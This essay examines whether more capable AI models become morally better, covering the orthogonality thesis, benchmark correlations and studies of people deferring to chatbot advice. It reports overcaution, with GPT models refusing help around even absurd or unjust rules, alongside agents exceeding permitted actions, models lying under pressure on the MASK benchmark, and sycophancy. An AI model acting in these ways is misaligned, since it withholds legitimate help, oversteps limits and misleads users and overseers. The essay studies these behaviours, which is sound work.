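Moral judgment draws on general abilities, such as foreseeing consequences and noticing contradictions, so more capable systems should be better at it. But moral mistakes are harder to correct than factual ones. Anyone can see when an eclipse prediction is wrong, while a society can hold a wrong moral belief for centuries. Language models also learn from text that contains a lot of bad moral reasoning.

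MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, shows how a system can get better at predicting moral judgments without getting closer to moral truth. As *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains, a professional ethicist trained the program by judging cases, such as a patient who refuses treatment. The program then predicted what that ethicist would say about new cases. It could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, although medical ethicists often do. A version that predicted its trainer perfectly would therefore have repeated all of the trainer's mistakes. Language models learn from many more people, but their developers still have to decide whose judgments to reward.

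A defender of the argument could reply that bad principles eventually conflict with other moral judgments, and that a capable reasoner will notice the conflict. This reply works only if most of the reasoner's starting points are sound. Otherwise, the reasoner may resolve the conflict by giving up the correct judgment and keeping the bad principle.

### Whether knowing moves anyone to act

According to motivational internalism, anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated, at least a little, to do it. Externalists think the motivation comes from something else, such as a desire to be good, which a person may lack. Their usual example is the amoralist, who agrees that stealing is wrong but doesn't care. Internalists reply that the amoralist doesn't really judge stealing to be wrong and is only repeating what other people call wrong.

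This reply preserves the premise about motivation but weakens the one about knowledge. Suppose a model could predict every correct moral verdict but had no tendency to act on any of them. By the internalist's standard, it would lack moral knowledge. A mind could then be extremely capable without gaining moral knowledge, so the argument still fails to connect capability with goodness.

Weakness of will is another problem. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) give the example of people who know they should donate their spare money but keep spending it on frivolous things. Socrates would say that they do not fully know this when they spend the money. Many modern internalists say instead that moral judgments reliably motivate people only to the extent that those people are rational. On this view, the argument needs a further premise, that greater capability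 brings this kind of rationality.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that knowledge need not bring good values. His orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, can vary independently, so that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. One of his examples is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions, such as a mind too simple to have a complicated goal.

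The thesis does not depend on moral anti-realism. Bostrom pointed out that it could be true even if moral facts existed that would motivate every fully rational agent. An agent could be superb at planning and still lack another part of rationality needed to grasp those facts or respond to them.

One objection is that such a powerful mind would reflect on its goal and see that paperclips are not worth making. Bostrom's supporters reply that the mind would judge any change of goal by its existing goal, and so would keep that goal because giving it up would lead to fewer paperclips. This reply assumes that reflection can only compare ways of reaching a goal. Someone who thinks reflection can also show that a goal is worthless will disagree, so the dispute again depends on whether moral knowledge motivates those who have it.

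The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, not about how likely a particular kind of training is to produce one with bad values. Developers train models on human writing and then reward behavior they want, which could make decent values common. Training can also reward the wrong thing, as when human raters favor flattering answers, and a more capable model may then be better at earning that reward. The thesis is therefore a good reply to the claim that capability guarantees goodness, but only evidence about actual models can show how often the two go together.

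### Recognizing reasons and acting on them

Such evidence might concern either of two abilities that the philosopher Seth Lazar distinguishes in his 2026 essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* Analytical competence is the ability to recognize and understand reasons, and practical competence is the disposition to act on them. People can have either without the other. Someone may know the right thing to do but not want to do it, or may be bad at moral theory but act well by instinct.

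Lazar thinks current models are probably now better at moral reasoning than the median human. In an early test with twelve written cases, judges who didn't know the source rated the models' analyses at least as highly as those written by people. His group later wrote 1,000 cases and found that models still picked out much the same morally relevant features when irrelevant details surrounded them.

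Another group had found that the best models met about 60–70% of the criteria that philosophers wrote for analyzing moral dilemmas. When Lazar's group asked models to write such criteria themselves, as the philosophers had, their scores rose as high as 89%. He concludes that reasoning about single written cases is "either solved or solvable". But a written case already leaves out most of the irrelevant detail of real life, and separating out that detail is a large part of noticing a moral problem.

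The models did less well when their judgments had to be consistent with each other. If a model rates saving ten people above saving one, it should choose saving ten over a third option at least as often as it chooses saving one over that option. Lazar's group tested models on 100 such series of options. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, while a base model scored 10%. Models seemed more coherent on topics close to their alignment training, so good behavior there may not carry over to unfamiliar situations, though Lazar's group has not tested this explanation yet.

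Lazar also describes a study of requests for help getting around rules, some of which were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved to be followed, and xAI's Grok would help in both cases. Claude and Google's Gemini distinguished the cases better. Lazar attributes the failures to post-training rather than a lack of capability.

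Most published tests cover only analytical competence. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on models' moral abilities and found that all but one asked for verdicts on cases, and only two used interactive scenarios. They believe models' moral understanding is far better than their behavior. They see this as an opportunity, because developers could use a model's good judgment to train its conduct.

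### Which safety scores rose with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how knowledge and behavior changed with capability in 26 chat models, the newest from around 2024. They combined each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks into a single score. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on various safety benchmarks, where a higher score always meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings were the same, and −100% means they were reversed.

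| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids popular misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treats social groups equally | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Avoids harmful conduct in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
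| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

More capable models knew more about ethics but were more sycophantic and did somewhat worse in the adventure games, where the differences between models were small. The TruthfulQA result reverses the 2021 trend, when larger models repeated more misconceptions.

The correlations do not show that capability itself caused the bad behavior, because the more capable models may also have been trained differently. Human feedback is an obvious possible cause of sycophancy, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the correlation was almost the same in base models (−65.6%).

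The group calls presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety "safetywashing". This can easily happen with calibration. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated 95.5% with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated only 20.1%. A company could therefore make a model more knowledgeable and report the better Brier score as evidence that the model had become better at judging its own limits.

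These results are mainly of historical interest because developers have since trained models against some of these behaviors, and the correlations may have changed. The results still show that scores for moral knowledge can rise while scores for conduct fall.

### Honesty and accuracy

A model is accurate if what it believes is true, and honest if it says what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures the two separately, with more than 1,500 test cases written to give a model a reason to lie. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model consistently gives when nothing pressures it to say something else. This definition does not require models to have beliefs in the way people do.

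Each case concerns a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps:

1. The model responds to a pressure prompt, for example a request for a press statement that would benefit from a false claim.
2. The model answers a neutral question about the same claim three times. For yes-or-no claims, it also answers two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, the group records that the model has no belief.
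3. Another language model works out which answer each response commits to. A program then compares the statement made under pressure with the belief, and the belief with the truth.

The table shows the possible results for the poverty example.

| Belief | Statement under pressure | Accurate | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | No |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Yes |
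| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | No |

In the last row, the model's answer is true but still counts as a lie, like that of the ignorant liar in the *Hippias Minor*. Evasive answers do not count as lies.

Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Many responses were evasive, so none of the leading models in the main comparison was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%).

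Part of the negative correlation may come from the method. A model with no consistent belief cannot lie by this definition, and larger models had consistent beliefs more often, so they had more opportunities to lie. The result is therefore stronger evidence that size does not make models honest than that it makes them dishonest.

One can also object that the models were playing a role or following instructions. The kinds of pressure prompt listed in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) include one that asks the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. Ren and colleagues avoided obvious fiction and wrote cases in which the output could plausibly mislead someone, but they did not test for an intent to deceive. When they asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its role, whether it had lied, its answers agreed with the benchmark's verdicts 83.6% of the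 time. This suggests that GPT-4o could usually tell that its statement was false, whether or not the behavior counts as lying.

Honesty also improved without any gain in knowledge. A sentence telling the model to be honest and truthful raised the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by 12.2% and 8.8%. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

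### Agents that overstep and agents that obey

More recent evidence about conduct is mixed. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to the actions it was permitted to take in internal tests. But in the airline simulation described earlier, Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models broke the rules less often than older ones.

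The airline results allow a comparison between generations, but they come from a small simulated world with explicit rules. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra concerned a much more capable model. It shows that capability had not made the model's conduct reliable enough for OpenAI to release it. But the decision is not a failure rate, so it does not show that the model overstepped more often than its predecessors would have on the same tasks.

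Agents with a lower violation rate can also do more harm if they do more work. An agent that oversteps in 1% of 1,000 tasks does so ten times, while one that oversteps in 0.5% of 10,000 tasks does so fifty times, perhaps with access to more important systems.

Neither case tests values directly. An agent may exceed its permissions because it misread them, and a breach that occurs in only some runs is weaker evidence of a wrong aim than one that occurs in every run. An agent may also follow rules without judging which ones deserve to be followed, as the GPT models did when they refused to help people get around absurd rules.

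### Moral advice that people rate highly

Many people will encounter a model's moral knowledge as advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

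These ratings measure how good the advice seemed to the participants. If people could reliably recognize the best moral advice, they would need experts less. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that such findings warrant some skepticism because the column's questions are so difficult.

The wording of the advice may also affect the ratings. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who had written them and preferred GPT-4's to those of university students. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style. Lazar likewise gives little weight to such ratings because length and style can sway them.

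### How people use the advice

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested whether people respond to the reasons in a model's advice or just to its recommendation. In one of the everyday dilemmas it used, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer who would pay $300.

In an experiment with 189 people, advice to act selfishly led to more selfish answers than advice to act generously. The difference was about the same whether the advice supposedly came from ChatGPT or from a human with a doctorate in philosophy, although participants considered the human more reliable.

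In another experiment, 490 people first asked a chatbot their own questions. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useless advice. For example, it told one participant with idle teammates to try daily interpretive dance and buy potted plants. Participants rated this chatbot far lower than the good one, but its later advice about the dilemma changed their answers about as much.

A third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for a selfish recommendation. Some participants read sensible reasons, some read only a restatement of the dilemma, and some read absurd reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated. Answers became about 7 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, when participants read only the restatement. The published averages imply a shift of about 10 points with sensible reasons, but the difference between these two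 groups was not statistically significant. Absurd reasons made answers about 7 points less selfish.

The researchers conclude that people accept a recommendation if nothing about it looks obviously wrong. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit from good reasons, and it tested only selfish advice. But if the conclusion is right, a model with subtly bad values could influence people as much as one with good values, because nothing in its advice would look obviously wrong.

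### Why moral deference seems worse

Most people see nothing odd in believing a physicist who says that there are more than four phases of matter. Believing that it is wrong to eat meat only because a friend said so seems odder. Sarah McGrath discussed this contrast in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009). Deference is "pure" if it concerns the moral question itself rather than the facts behind it, such as how farms treat animals.

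In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills argued that people should aim for moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why an act is wrong and to apply the same reasons to new cases. Someone else's word can give a person a true moral belief but usually not this understanding. A person who keeps a promise only because a chatbot recommended it does the right thing but doesn't act on the reasons that make it right. Other critics of moral deference say it limits moral growth or is inauthentic.

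Defenders of moral deference reply that moral mistakes harm other people. David Enoch argued in 2014 that people should sometimes defer to reduce the risk of wronging someone. If an adviser makes fewer mistakes, people who insist on their own judgment put others at greater risk for the sake of their own moral education. People can also follow the advice now and try to understand the reasons later.

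This is a strong reply if the adviser is right more often, but that is hard to establish. A novice can check an astronomer's predictions of eclipses, but moral advisers have no similar record to check. This is a more serious problem for epistemic authority in ethics than in medicine. High ratings don't solve the problem, since they may reflect the adviser's style rather than whether the advice is right.

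Landes, Voinea and Uszkai suggest using AI advisers for inspiration rather than deference. Deference is like believing someone who says it is raining, while inspiration is like seeing the rain after someone points to the window. Even an unreliable model can inspire people if its output includes questions and considerations they had overlooked, because they judge the considerations for themselves. This also lets them practise moral judgment, which they might otherwise lose, much as drivers who always rely on GPS can lose their sense of direction. The laptop experiments suggest that people will not always use advice this way unless the design encourages it.

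### Flawed values that a model cannot detect

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic warns that training is imperfect and that a version of the model could have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. Anthropic therefore asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it, even when Claude is confident it is right.

Good calibration about facts would not reveal such a flaw. If training had given a model a slight bias toward its developer's products, the model could still estimate every product's failure rate perfectly, and so score well on calibration, while recommending the developer's products too often. Researchers also can't measure calibration about values in the same way, because they have no agreed answers about what a model should value to check it against.

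Testing how well a model predicts its own conduct could reveal more. A tester could ask a model how often it will exceed its permissions in 100 tasks, then count the breaches. A model that predicts one breach and commits eight has misjudged its own behavior. If it correctly predicts eight and reports that prediction honestly, developers learn of the problem in advance. Current agents forecast their own success poorly, which is a reason to doubt that they would predict their misconduct well, though the two tasks differ.

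Contradictions can also expose a flaw without an answer key. If a model condemns a bribe in one case but approves of it when only the names differ, at least one of the judgments is wrong. But a model with consistently bad values would pass this test. It could also predict its own conduct perfectly and approve of it, because it would judge that conduct by the values that produced it. To find that kind of flaw, people have to compare the model's conduct with their own standards.
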